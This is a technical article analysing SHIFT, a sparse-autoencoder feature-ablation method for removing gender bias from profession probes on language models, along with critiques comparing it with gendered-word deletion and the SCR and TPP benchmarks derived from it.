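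To find out whether dictionary features were necessary, Marks and colleagues also tried to run SHIFT on neurons. They gave up because they could interpret essentially none of the neurons with large effects, and so could not judge which to remove. Instead of human judgment, they used a skyline, a comparison method given information the tested method lacks. They used the balanced set's gender labels to find the 55 neurons (43 for Gemma) that contributed most to predicting gender correctly, and fixed each at its average value.

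The neuron skyline did worse than SHIFT on both models, even though it used labels that SHIFT did not have. On Pythia, it achieved about half of SHIFT's gain in profession accuracy before retraining and a third of its gain in worst-group accuracy. On Gemma, it left the classifier worse than before, with 5.6% accuracy in the worst group. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons that matter most for gender are also useful for profession, so removing them loses information about both.

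However, the comparison holds the number of units fixed, and in the grammar tasks it took many more neurons than features to explain a model's performance. The neuron skyline is therefore good evidence that ablating a short list of neurons cannot remove the bias. It is weaker evidence about ablating several thousand, though no person could read a list that long.

### Where the errors fall

Profession accuracy averages over two very different halves of the balanced set, one where gender and profession agree and one where they conflict. The published columns are enough to separate them. As before, let A be the accuracy where the two agree and B the accuracy where they conflict, now in percent. The profession score is the average of A and B, and together with the earlier identity for the gender score this gives

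A = profession + gender − 50

B = profession − gender + 50

| Classifier | Pythia: agree | Pythia: conflict | Gemma: agree | Gemma: conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 99.3 | 24.5 | 99.6 | 35.8 |
| Neuron skyline | 98.7 | 52.3 | 99.4 | 30.8 |
| Feature skyline | 92.8 | 84.2 | 84.5 | 77.1 |
| SHIFT | 92.5 | 84.5 | 77.5 | 74.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 95.1 | 91.1 | 97.4 | 92.6 |
| Oracle | 92.4 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 94.4 |

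The original probes were almost never wrong when the gender and profession cues agreed. When the cues conflicted, the probes predicted the profession associated with the person's gender about three times in four on Pythia and nearly two times in three on Gemma.

On Pythia, SHIFT lowered accuracy on the agreeing half from 99.3% to 92.5%, close to the oracle's 92.4%. The original probe scored higher because it used gender, which gives the right answer on those biographies. A drop of about seven points is what one should expect when a classifier stops using gender.

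On Gemma, accuracy on the agreeing biographies fell from 99.6% to 77.5%, which is 18 points below the oracle. Marks and colleagues write that the ablation damaged Gemma's performance but not Pythia's. This damage is hard to see in the first table, where profession accuracy rises from 67.7% to 76.0%. That rise averages a gain of 38.7 points on the conflicting biographies and a loss of 22.1 points on the agreeing ones.

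### Why Gemma needed retraining

Ablation alone accounted for much more of the improvement in Pythia than in Gemma. It raised Pythia's profession accuracy by 26.6 points, out of a total gain of 31.2, but raised Gemma's by only 8.3 points out of 27.3. When Marks and colleagues first released the work, they had tested only Pythia and wrote that ablation provided the bulk of the improvement, which does not hold for Gemma.

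Gemma's worst-group accuracy after ablation, 50.0%, gives a clue to what went wrong. The worst group must be in the conflicting half, because the agreeing half averages 77.5% and its other group would need more than 100% to produce that average. The conflicting half averages 74.5%, so its other group must have been at about 99%. The classifier was getting nearly all the male nurses right and half the female professors, or the reverse.

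A shifted threshold would produce this pattern. The invented classifier was an extreme case, since it answered "professor" every time after losing its pronoun feature. Favoring one profession in this way doesn't depend on gender, which fits the near-ideal gender score of 51.5% and the mediocre profession score. If the agreeing half split the same way, accuracy there was about 55% for one profession and 100% for the other.

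Retraining can correct the classifier's threshold and let it use other evidence for profession. Gemma probably needed retraining more, since Marks and colleagues kept only three features from its circuit, compared with 12 from Pythia's. After retraining, Gemma's accuracy reached 97.4% on the agreeing half and 92.6% on the conflicting half.

The gap between the two halves is a rough measure of whether the retrained probes went back to using gender. Retraining narrowed it from 8.0 points to 4.0 on Pythia but widened it from 3.0 to 4.8 on Gemma. The gaps after retraining are small next to the original gaps of 75 and 64 points, so Marks and colleagues are justified in saying that retraining restored performance without bringing the bias back, at least in these two models.

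In practice, the optional fourth step of SHIFT, retraining, was necessary for Gemma. Someone with only ambiguous data would have noticed the drop in accuracy on the half where gender and profession agree. They couldn't have told how much of the drop was damage and how much was the normal result of no longer using gender, but retraining is sensible either way.

### Why the feature skyline is not an upper bound

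The feature skyline uses the balanced set, instead of a human judge, to choose which features to ablate. Marks and colleagues ranked the circuit's features by their contribution to predicting gender on that set, then ablated the top 55 for Pythia and 43 for Gemma, without retraining. Because the skyline uses gender labels, one might expect it to set an upper limit on what a human judge could achieve.

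It doesn't. On Pythia the two methods tie on profession accuracy at 88.5%, but SHIFT's worst group is at 76.0% and the skyline's at 62.9%. There are several reasons why the skyline can lose:

- It ranks features by their effect on gender, with no regard to their effect on profession. A feature that responds to women in medical jobs could rank high and be ablated, although part of what it carries is relevant to the task. A person who reads the feature may decide to keep it.
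- It scores features one at a time, so it can underrate features that duplicate each other.
- The number to ablate is copied from SHIFT. Nothing makes 55 the best number for a list chosen in another way.
- It does not optimise worst-group accuracy at all. A ranking by average effect can leave one group badly served.

The best subset of the circuit for any of the three scores is therefore unknown. Finding it would mean testing combinations of features directly on the balanced set, and there are far too many combinations to try.

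The skyline's worst-group accuracy of 62.9% on Pythia doesn't fit its average accuracy on the conflicting half, which works out at 84.2%. Even if one of the two groups in that half were perfect, the other would be at 68.4%. SHIFT with retraining on Gemma has a much smaller mismatch in the opposite direction, where the worst group (92.9%) scores slightly above the average of the conflicting half (92.6%). The group accuracies probably come from a somewhat different sample of biographies than the averages, in which case estimates for single groups, such as the 99% above, are only approximate. The ordering on Pythia doesn't change, because even 68.4% is well below SHIFT's 76.0%.

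The similarity between SHIFT and the skyline is weaker evidence than it seems for Marks and colleagues' claim that their judgments were optimal or close to it, because both methods chose from the same short list. Any two sets of 55 features out of 67 share at least 43. On Gemma, where each method chose 43 features out of 46, the two lists can differ by at most three features, yet the skyline did 4.8 points better on profession accuracy and 6.7 points better in the worst group. Most of the selection had therefore already happened when the threshold produced the circuit, and the inspectors decided which few features to spare. Results for ablating the whole circuit would have measured the value of that decision directly.

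### Later runs on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B

Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 to test CircuitLasso, their search method that uses sparse regression and takes less compute, and extended it to Gemma-2-9B. They do not mark which rows of their results come from their own runs, but comparing the rows with the original figures makes it fairly clear.

For Pythia, Yin and colleagues' figures for the original probe, SHIFT and SHIFT with retraining match those of Marks and colleagues to the last decimal in every column. These rows almost certainly repeat the published numbers. Yin and colleagues also timed a SHIFT run on Pythia, but it selected a different list of 49 features and would be unlikely to reproduce all six SHIFT accuracies exactly. The new Pythia results are for CircuitLasso, which performs about as well as SHIFT on this model. After ablation, CircuitLasso scored 90.5%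 on profession and 75.8% in the worst group, compared with 88.5% and 76.0% for SHIFT. After retraining, CircuitLasso scored 94.2% and 88.7%, compared with 93.1% and 89.0% for SHIFT.

The Gemma-2-2B rows do differ from the original ones, so they appear to be new runs:

| Classifier on Gemma-2-2B | Profession: Marks and colleagues | Profession: Yin and colleagues | Worst group: Marks and colleagues | Worst group: Yin and colleagues |
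|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 67.7 | 69.6 | 18.2 | 4.1 |
| SHIFT | 76.0 | 72.8 | 50.0 | 43.7 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 95.0 | 94.2 | 92.9 | 92.4 |
| Oracle | 95.0 | 95.1 | 93.1 | 91.7 |

The largest difference, 14 points, is in the original probe's worst group. That row involves no human judgment, and Yin and colleagues also give layer 22 as their example for this model. The ambiguous set doesn't determine how a probe should classify male nurses and female professors, so two probes trained on it can agree almost perfectly on the training data and still classify those groups quite differently.

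The most important result, SHIFT with retraining, came within a point of the original on both profession and worst-group accuracy, although Yin and colleagues' run selected 65 features and the original circuit had 46. This is some evidence that the method tolerates differences in who inspects the features and which ones they see. The results for the intermediate stage, ablation without retraining, differed by 3.2 points on profession accuracy and 6.3 points on worst-group accuracy.

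These differences also matter when judging CircuitLasso's accuracy. Here are the remaining results from Yin and colleagues for the two Gemma models. According to their caption, the gender column measures how well gender can be predicted from the classifier's representation rather than agreement with the gender label, so it may not be comparable with the gender column in the first table.

| Classifier | 2B: profession | 2B: gender | 2B: worst group | 9B: profession | 9B: gender | 9B: worst group |
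|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 69.6 | 79.5 | 4.1 | 70.8 | 78.2 | 23.4 |
| Probe on SAE features | 90.5 | 51.5 | 87.5 | 95.0 | 50.5 | 91.0 |
| SHIFT | 72.8 | 51.6 | 43.7 | 77.1 | 52.8 | 67.9 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2 | 52.4 | 92.4 | 96.0 | 51.3 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 81.5 | 50.3 | 69.8 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 95.1 | 52.8 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 50.5 | 91.5 |
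| Oracle | 95.1 | 50.2 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 50.0 | 90.5 |

Before retraining, CircuitLasso's profession accuracy was 4.7 points higher than that of Yin and colleagues' own run of SHIFT on Gemma-2-2B, but only 1.5 points higher than the 76.0% that Marks and colleagues reported for SHIFT. After retraining, these leads shrank to 0.9 and 0.1 points. Neither group reported the spread over repeated runs, so leads of this size could easily be noise. Yin and colleagues claim only comparable accuracy with less computation. They attribute any small advantage to working directly on separated features rather than to the circuit search.

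CircuitLasso also helps explain why Gemma needs retraining. On Gemma-2-2B, its classifier scored only 77.5%, with a worst-group score of 50.5%, until retraining raised these to 95.1% and 92.9%. Disturbed later layers can't explain the low scores, because the classifier takes the edited features as direct input. The simplest explanation is that the classifier's weights and constant no longer suit the remaining features, and the same mismatch is likely to be a large part of SHIFT's trouble on this model.

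Gemma-2-9B's results were similar to those of the smaller Gemma model. Ablation alone raised SHIFT's profession accuracy by 6.3 points, and retraining added another 18.9. Worst-group accuracy gained more from ablation, rising from 23.4% to 67.9%, and reached 90.3% after retraining. In both Gemma models, the classifier is some way from usable until the probe is retrained. Pythia is the only one of the three models where ablation produced most of the gain in profession accuracy.

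On Gemma-2-9B, both retrained methods scored above the oracle on profession, and CircuitLasso also beat it in the worst group, although Yin and colleagues call the oracle an upper bound. The oracle is one probe fitted to a finite sample of balanced biographies, so small differences in either direction are unsurprising. A probe that uses a smaller set of relevant features may generalise slightly better because it has fewer irrelevant features to fit by accident.

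The probe on SAE features is the comparison that most weakens the case for SHIFT. Yin and colleagues trained it directly on the same dictionary features, with the irrelevant ones set to zero, so it needs no circuit and no editing inside the language model. Retrained SHIFT beat it by 9.1 points of profession accuracy on Pythia, 3.7 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.0 on Gemma-2-9B, where the probe had the better worst-group accuracy (91.0% against 90.3%). Three models are too few to establish a trend, but on the largest, searching for a circuit barely improved accuracy.

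## Does it do more than delete gendered words?

SHIFT with retraining brought Pythia's profession classifier to 93.1% accuracy and 89.0% in its worst group. Deleting words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs" from the biographies and training an ordinary probe on what is left does about as well, with much less work. The 2025 forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* made this comparison. It was most likely written by the AI safety researcher Tim Hua, though Marks's reply calls the author only "Tim". Hua concluded that the biographies are too easy a test for SHIFT, but said that this does not make SHIFT a bad method.

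### Ten features in the embedding layer

Ten of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues ablated in Pythia belong to the embedding layer, a lookup table that gives a token the same vector in every sentence. A feature at this point can therefore respond only to the token itself and never to its context. Write e(k) for the vector of token k. Ablating feature i replaces that vector, in every text, with

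e′(k) = e(k) − fᵢ(e(k)) vᵢ

This ablation edits the lookup table, so "she" keeps its place in the sentence, but its vector loses the part that the feature represents. If the feature tracks feminine pronouns, the edit comes close to deleting them.

Hua ablated only these ten features, then only the other 45. The table compares his results with the published ones for all 55. No row includes retraining, and all figures are percentages on the balanced set.

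| Features ablated in Pythia | Profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| 10 in the embedding layer | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| 45 elsewhere | 84 | 58.5 |
| All 55 | 88.5 | 76.0 |

Ablating only the ten embedding features gives 23.7 of the 26.6 points that SHIFT added to profession accuracy, and 47.9 of the 51.6 points that it added in the worst group. Ablating only the other 45 features also gives most of the gain in profession accuracy (about 22 points). The two gains add up to far more than 26.6 points, so the two sets must largely have the same effect. This makes sense if both weaken one signal, the pronoun, which the embedding layer writes into the residual stream and later features carry to later layers. Once ablating either set has made gender a weaker signal than profession, weakening it further changes few answers.

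Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, including Marks, had already published a similar check in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024). They ablated gender-related features at different places in Pythia and measured profession accuracy for professors and nurses.

| Where they ablated features | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59% |
| Embedding layer and layers 0–4 | 88% |
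| Embedding layer only | 86% |
| Layers 0–4, without the embedding layer | 84% |
| Layers 3–4 | 81% |
| Layers 3–4, residual stream only | 79% |
| Layer 4, residual stream only, with a newer type of SAE | 90% |

A newer type of dictionary keeps only the k largest feature strengths. A single one, placed at the layer the probe reads, slightly outperformed the original setup's 16 older dictionaries, but not SHIFT with retraining. The ablation therefore doesn't need the embedding layer.

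A feature in layer 4 can depend on single words just as much as one in the embedding layer, so this is a weaker defence of SHIFT than it may seem. The vector for "she" stays in the residual stream through later layers, and ablating a later feature that is active only on "she" removes the same information. The fourth-layer feature for female-related words that Marks and colleagues rejected may well work this way. Showing that SHIFT does more than edit words would require finding ablated features that respond to gender where the text contains no gendered word, and measuring how much of the gain comes from them. Neither Hua nor Karvonen and colleagues broke the features down this way.

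### Training on biographies without the words

For the deletion baseline, Hua removed pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered honorifics from the biographies and trained a new linear probe on the ambiguous set. At Pythia's layer 1, the probe reached 93.7% profession accuracy and 89.2% in the worst group. This matches SHIFT with retraining, without requiring a sparse autoencoder, a circuit or a person to read 67 features.

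At layer 4, however, where Marks and colleagues had placed their probe, the same procedure reached only 86.5%, 6.6 points less than SHIFT with retraining. Hua calls this "not great". Marks's reply doesn't mention it, although this is the only comparison at the same layer, and it favors SHIFT.

There are at least two possible explanations for the gap. By layer 4, the model may have inferred the person's gender from words that aren't on Hua's list, such as "husband" or a first name. SHIFT would then remove gender information that his deletion misses, since some of the features that Marks and colleagues rejected detect names, though deleting a longer list of words might remove it too. Alternatively, deletion may leave sentences so broken that the later layers handle them badly, and the probe loses information about profession. Only the first explanation predicts errors that lean towards gender,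 so a gender score for the layer 4 probe would help to distinguish the two. Hua reports neither a gender score nor a worst-group score for that probe.

He also tried a probe that hardly uses a language model at all. It reads the embedding vectors, averaged over the biography, before any attention or MLP block has processed them. If token k occurs nₖ times in a biography of T tokens, the probe's score is

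w·z + c = Σₖ (nₖ / T) (w·e(k)) + c

Each token has a fixed weight, w·e(k), and the probe adds up the weights of the tokens in the text. Word order makes no difference, so the probe is a word-count classifier whose weights come from the embedding table. Pythia's embeddings worked less well, so Hua used those of another model. After he deleted the gendered words, a probe trained on the ambiguous set scored 92.7% on balanced data. The oracle, trained on balanced data at the same point in the model, scored 89%. The gap is probably noise, because a probe with worse training data should not beat the oracle, and Hua notes that this happened with one particular random seed. Still, word counts are clearly enough to tell nurses from professors.

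On Pythia, both SHIFT and word deletion already match the oracle's profession accuracy, so the biographies leave little room for a better method to score higher.

Deletion does so well partly because the gender labels came from pronouns, which are among the words Hua deleted. Other words still carry some gender information, but deletion only has to make gender a weaker signal than profession, and it evidently does.

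### Marks's reply

Replying to the post, Marks accepted the main criticism, that a simpler method using the same resources can match SHIFT on this task. He then distinguished two things such a test can show.

The first question is whether SHIFT works as intended. It could have failed because ablation left enough gender information for the classifier to learn to use it again. That did not happen, and Hua's results don't change this. The second question is whether SHIFT beats simple alternatives, and Marks conceded that the deletion baseline refutes the claim that it does. The original experiment included one competing method that needs no disambiguating labels, concept bottleneck probing, in which the classifier's only inputs are the similarities between a text's representation and a set of concept vectors. Marks and colleagues reported that it reached 83.3% profession accuracy on Pythia and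 67.7% in the worst group, so word deletion is a much stronger competitor.

Marks thinks people underrate this second question. He expected some readers to defend SHIFT by arguing that deleting words is a trick that will fail on other tasks, while nothing suggests that SHIFT will. He called the claim about SHIFT "a bit shaky". If SHIFT works on the biographies only because it in effect deletes gendered words, it should fail wherever deletion fails.

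He said he was uncertain about this and that only experiments could settle it. He saw "very weak evidence" in SHIFT's favour in the Pythia results without embedding features and in the Gemma results, where the original experiment did not involve the embedding layer. The evidence does seem very weak, because later features can also depend on single words.

Marks repeated the concern in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability progress* (2025), where he argues that researchers who study the internals of models should prove their insights on tasks that other methods cannot solve. He gives the cautionary example of saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image a classifier relied on. The maps looked just as convincing for a network with random weights, so the technique was probably doing little more than detecting edges. Marks writes that he will worry that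 SHIFT is "fancy token deletion" until someone finds a task where deletion fails and SHIFT succeeds. He also grants that collecting or generating new data that isolates gender would work better than SHIFT, so his claim for SHIFT covers only cases where such data are unavailable.

Marks offered one advantage of SHIFT, which he called minor: it can expose a spurious correlation that nobody has noticed, whereas deletion requires knowing the cue beforehand. Hua did have to know that the problem was gender before he could write his list. But the experiment did not test this advantage, because Marks and colleagues also knew the cue. In another comment from 2025, Marks wrote that he was not sure interpretability is useful for discovering such correlations. He was impressed instead that someone who already knows the cue can remove it without labels for it.

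Word-based methods could probably share this advantage. Someone could fit a word-count classifier to the ambiguous set, sort the words by weight and ask a person to cross out those unrelated to being a nurse or a professor. "She" would be near the top of the list. Like SHIFT's inspector, the person would not need to suspect gender in advance, but they would read words instead of interpreting features. Neither Hua nor Marks discusses this version, but it would be a fairer comparison for SHIFT than a fixed list, and it would also show whether features capture anything that words don't.

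### Cues that a word list cannot capture

Deleting gendered words works on the biographies because English has few pronouns and honorifics, and their gender rarely depends on context. Many other cues are more numerous or depend more on context. Covering the metal marker in the X-rays, for example, would not have hidden which hospital an image came from, because most other regions of the image also revealed it.

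For text, Marks said that a task Karvonen and colleagues had already built from Amazon reviews might be suitable. Each review has a product category and a rating, and the biased training data link the two, as if every book review were positive and every CD review negative. A classifier meant to recognise the category may then learn to recognise sentiment instead. Deleting "great" and "terrible" would weaken that cue, but a short list of words would miss complaints such as "I sent it back after a week", which has no obviously negative word, and "I wanted to love this", which has a positive one. A long enough list might still be enough, since the sentiment cue only has to become weaker than the category cue.

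Karvonen and colleagues ran an automated version of SHIFT on these reviews, with a language model in place of the human judge, but they report no word-deletion baseline. They ran it only on Gemma-2-2B, because probes on Pythia-70M were poor at identifying the product category. They wanted to compare sparse autoencoders with one another, so they had no particular reason to include a rival method.

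When Karvonen and colleagues trained probes on the ambiguous biographies with Gemma-2-2B, the probes relied mainly on profession, whereas with Pythia they had relied mainly on gender. They therefore ablated the profession features to get a better gender classifier. Gender accuracy on balanced data rose from 64% to 83% for professors and nurses, and from 69% to 94% for architects and journalists. Profession shows in many more words than gender does, such as "clinical", "patients", "lecture" and "published", so deleting a list of pronouns and titles would not remove it. Feature ablation can evidently weaken a cue spread over many words.

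These figures are optimistic because they are the best that any tested SAE achieved. The new target, gender, is also easy to read from pronouns, so the probe had a strong signal to use once the profession signal was weaker. There was no deletion baseline, so deleting a long list of professional words, perhaps chosen by the word-count method above, might have worked just as well.

Later work has reused the test without adding that comparison. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes the biographies and the Amazon reviews. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and *Aligned Training* (2026) use the resulting score to compare ways of building the dictionaries. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses images, where there are no words to delete, but it selects features by comparing their average strength on training images with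 and without the cue. This requires labels for the cue, and SHIFT is meant to work without them.

As of October 2026, no published work seems to compare SHIFT with word deletion on a task where the cue is not carried by single words. The experiment would take little work, since the Amazon data, the Gemma dictionaries and the code for the automated version of SHIFT already exist.

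## Spurious correlation removal as an automatic score

SHIFT's accuracy depends partly on the dictionary. If a sparse autoencoder represents gender with a few dedicated features, ablating them removes gender and little else. If it spreads gender over many features, or mixes it with profession, ablation works less well or does more harm. Karvonen and colleagues used this dependence to compare sparse autoencoders. Developers have no list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against, so they had mostly compared designs by reconstruction error and the number of active features, neither of which measures whether the features are useful.

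The resulting test, spurious correlation removal (SCR), keeps SHIFT's ambiguous and balanced datasets. To automate the test, Karvonen and colleagues replaced the circuit search with a formula and the human inspector with a language model, and dropped the retraining step.

### Choosing features by formula

In this test the SAE reads the same layer as the probe, so no later layers lie between a feature and the classifier. The probe multiplies its weights w by the averaged activation z, and z is a sum of features, so the logit splits exactly into one term per feature:

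w·z(x) + c = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) (w·vᵢ) + terms for the offset and the SAE error

Here gᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i averaged over the tokens of text x, and vᵢ is its direction. The attribution score of a feature for some class is

Iᵢ = (w·vᵢ) (μᵢ⁺ − μᵢ⁻)

where μᵢ⁺ is the feature's mean strength on texts of that class and μᵢ⁻ its mean strength on the other texts. The first factor is the amount by which one unit of the feature moves the logit. The second is the difference in the feature's activity between the classes, so a feature that is equally active in both scores zero, however much weight the probe gives it. In the invented classifier from the account of SHIFT, the pronoun feature scores 5 × (1 − 0) = 5 on the ambiguous set. Nursing words score 2 × (1 − 0) = 2, and academic words score −2 × (0 − 1) = 2.

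Pronouns rank highest, but the formula, like the indirect effect, doesn't measure whether a feature is relevant to the intended label. Karvonen and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. The first is close to SHIFT. They take the features with the largest attribution to the biased probe and have a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge each one from the same kinds of evidence that SHIFT's inspector sees. They then ablate only the features that the model judges unrelated to the intended label. The model's ratings agreed moderately with their own.

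In the alternative, which uses no judge, Karvonen and colleagues train a separate probe to predict the cue itself and ablate the features with the largest attribution to that probe. In balanced data, nursing words are as common in men's biographies as in women's, so the nursing feature has zero attribution to a gender probe and is not ablated. But like the feature skyline of the original experiment, this version uses labels for the cue, so its score is evidence about the dictionary but not about whether a person without gender labels would have picked the same features.

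### The score on the profession results

Karvonen and colleagues express the improvement as a share of the largest improvement one could expect:

S = (A_ablated − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base and A_ablated are the biased probe's accuracies on the intended label before and after the ablation, and A_oracle is the oracle's accuracy. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means that ablation did as well as unconfounded training. Applied to the profession accuracies from the original SHIFT experiment, which used a human judge and features from many places in the model, the formula gives:

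| Model | Base | Ablated | Oracle | S | Retrained | S if retraining counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 61.9 | 88.5 | 93.0 | 0.86 | 93.1 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 67.7 | 76.0 | 95.0 | 0.30 | 95.0 | 1.00 |

On this scale, SHIFT mostly succeeds on Pythia and mostly fails on Gemma. But most of Gemma's 0.70 shortfall comes from the mismatch between the probe and its edited input, which retraining repaired. The invented classifier is the extreme case, with an S of 0 after the ablation and 1 after retraining.

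A low score can therefore mean that gender information is still there, that the ablation also removed useful information, or only that the probe needs refitting. Refitting a linear probe takes very little compute, so compute alone doesn't explain why the score leaves this step out. If the score included refitting, both models in the table would score 1.00 and the test could not rank them. Leaving it out separates the scores, but some of the difference then comes from a fault that any user would fix. It also leaves untested whether a refitted probe would use gender again.

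The score also requires a suitably biased probe. Karvonen and colleagues found that the strength of the bias depended on training details such as batch size. With a large batch size, a probe on Gemma-2-2B had below 55% accuracy on gender, so it carried almost no gender signal, while smaller batches gave a mixture of both signals. They also chose pairs of classes for which the biased probe reached at least 60% on each attribute. This is reasonable for a benchmark, since a small gap between base and oracle accuracy makes the score unstable. With a gap of 5 points, a one-point error in the ablated accuracy moves S by 0.2, compared with 0.03 for Pythia's gap of 31.1 points. But the experimenters therefore partly create the bias that the dictionary is credited with removing.

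### Results by type of autoencoder

Karvonen and colleagues averaged the score over several pairs of classes, including professors and nurses, architects and journalists, and pairs of product categories from the Amazon reviews. They ablated up to 50 features, a limit they chose by raising it until the differences between SAEs became statistically significant. Larger models needed more features. The best dictionary raised the raw accuracy of Pythia's profession classifier from 72% to 91% for professors and nurses, and from 63% to 88% for architects and journalists.

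On Gemma-2-2B, two newer designs, TopK and JumpReLU, clearly beat the standard SAE with its sparsity penalty. TopK keeps only the k largest feature strengths, and JumpReLU sets a feature to zero when its strength is below that feature's own threshold. Both did best with 20 to 100 features active on an average token. Across SAEs, scores with and without the language-model judge correlated at r = 0.81, so the judge-free score accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the judged one (r² ≈ 0.66). That is enough to separate good dictionaries from bad ones, and it justified dropping the judge for routine use. But the two scores could easily rank similar dictionaries in opposite orders.

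*SAEBench*, which Karvonen and Rager also led, made the judge-free version standard in 2025. It avoided a language-model judge because of the cost and possible biases, and chose features by attribution to a probe trained on the cue. It extended the data to four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories. It ablated between 5 and 500 features, and used 20 for the main results because a person could still inspect that many. As in SHIFT, the SAE error term stays in the probe's input.

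*SAEBench* scored more than 200 SAEs of seven types. On Gemma-2-2B, the best were Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries. A small set of features has to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger set that includes it has to do the same, and so on. This encourages a broad concept such as gender to keep its own feature instead of splitting into dozens of narrow ones. The original design with a sparsity penalty did worst. Moderate sparsity again worked best. The Matryoshka advantage did not appear on the smaller Pythia-160M, which *SAEBench* attributes to that model's weaker representations of professions and demographics.

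Most types of SAE scored lower as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 features to 65,000, even though wider dictionaries reconstructed activations better and had features that were easier to describe. The likely cause is feature splitting, in which a wide dictionary replaces one general feature with several specific ones, so that ablating 20 features removes less of the concept. Later measurements by Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, allow a closer look at two publicly available dictionaries for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B:

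| Features ablated | Score, 16,000 features | Score, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.215 | 0.114 |
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 0.263 |
| 50 | 0.410 | 0.349 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.364 |
| 500 | 0.302 | 0.351 |

The wider dictionary scores far lower at first and catches up at around 100 features, as expected if it splits the cue across more features. *SAEBench* reported that wider dictionaries still did worse at larger ablation sizes for most designs, so these two dictionaries don't settle whether wider ones generally catch up. Scores in both columns also stay well below 1. At best, ablation with these dictionaries closed about two fifths of the gap to the oracle.

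### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR needs texts with two labels each, and few datasets have them. Karvonen and colleagues added a companion score, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), that needs only one. For each class in a dataset, for example each of five professions, they train a probe to recognise it. They then ablate the features with the highest attribution to one class and measure how much accuracy every probe loses:

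TPP = (average loss of the targeted class's probe) − (average loss of the other probes)

If ablating the accountant features lowers the accountant probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and that of the other four probes by an average of 3, that class contributes 0.17. A high score means the dictionary stores related concepts in separate features, so someone can remove one concept and leave the rest alone.

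In the first experiments TopK and JumpReLU beat the standard design here too, and the scores with and without the judge correlated at 0.88. In *SAEBench* the Matryoshka SAEs again came first within the usual range of sparsity. But TPP tended to rise when more than 400 features were active per token, far more than people usually want to read. SAEs trained on a language model with random weights also scored higher on TPP than SAEs trained on the real model. *SAEBench* warned against comparing the two, since probes on a random model start from much lower accuracy, but a score that can be higher for a random network needs careful handling. SCR was clearly higher for SAEs trained on the real model.

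### How far to trust the score

A high SCR score means that ablating a short list of features made the tested probe rely less on the cue and more on the intended label, for the tested pairs of classes. Editing activations does not in general produce a high score. Chanin, who had worked on *SAEBench*, built two broken versions of a real SAE, one with its directions shuffled among the features and one with random weights. The real SAE scored 0.208 with ten features ablated, and both broken ones scored −0.002.

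It is much less clear whether a higher score means a better dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues recommended checking that the score rises during training. In their runs it did, reaching 85% of its final value after the first tenth of training. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens, more than seven times as many as Karvonen and colleagues used, and fitted the trend in the score after the first 100 million. With 50 or more features ablated, the score fell over the rest of training for all four SAEs, and with ten features ablated it fell for two. These findings are compatible because the early rise that Karvonen and colleagues saw took place within the first 100 million tokens, which Chanin left out of the fit. Together, they suggest that the score responds to the first, coarse stage of learning and is a poor guide to later improvement.

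In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that scores based on language models are too noisy to tell designs apart, and they create artificial activations by adding up known directions. Chanin later trained 35 SAEs on these activations and compared each one's SCR score with how closely its directions matched the true ones. The rank correlation was +0.65 with ten features ablated, −0.31 with 50 and −0.64 with 500, so better dictionaries tended to score lower in the last two cases. Even with ten ablated, a perfect dictionary made from the true features ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

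Over-ablation could explain this. A perfect dictionary would represent a simple cue with only one or two features, so a fixed quota of 10 or 500 means also ablating unrelated features, some of which the probe may need. A messier dictionary spreads the cue across more features, so the quota includes fewer unrelated ones. A score that used the best number of features for each SAE would be fairer, but finding that number requires labels from the balanced set.

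Chanin concluded that nobody should use SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs. His evidence on true quality comes from artificial data. On three variants of that data, the correlation between SCR and true quality at ten features ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, with only five trained SAEs and one random seed for each. The exact numbers are therefore unreliable, but such an unstable correlation is a reason not to choose between designs by this score. His objection concerns SCR as a measure of general quality. For someone who wants to debias a particular classifier, accuracy after ablation is still what matters, and even a perfect dictionary is the wrong choice if it does worse at the fixed quota.

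### Use in later papers

Researchers have used the score mainly to compare SAE designs, usually as part of the *SAEBench* suite. Differences between similar designs are often too small for the score to detect reliably. Chanin ran the test five times on one SAE with different random seeds and estimated that two single runs must differ by at least 0.031 with ten features ablated, and by 0.086 with 500, for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. When he trained four variants of the Matryoshka design from three seeds each, a different variant scored highest for each seed with ten features ablated.

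A second use of SCR is to test whether an SAE still works after its language model has changed. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, included SCR among the tests they ran after pruning a model, which means setting many of its weights to zero so that it takes less compute to run. They concluded from all the tests together that an SAE trained on the original model still works on the pruned one, though slightly less well than a new SAE trained on the pruned model.

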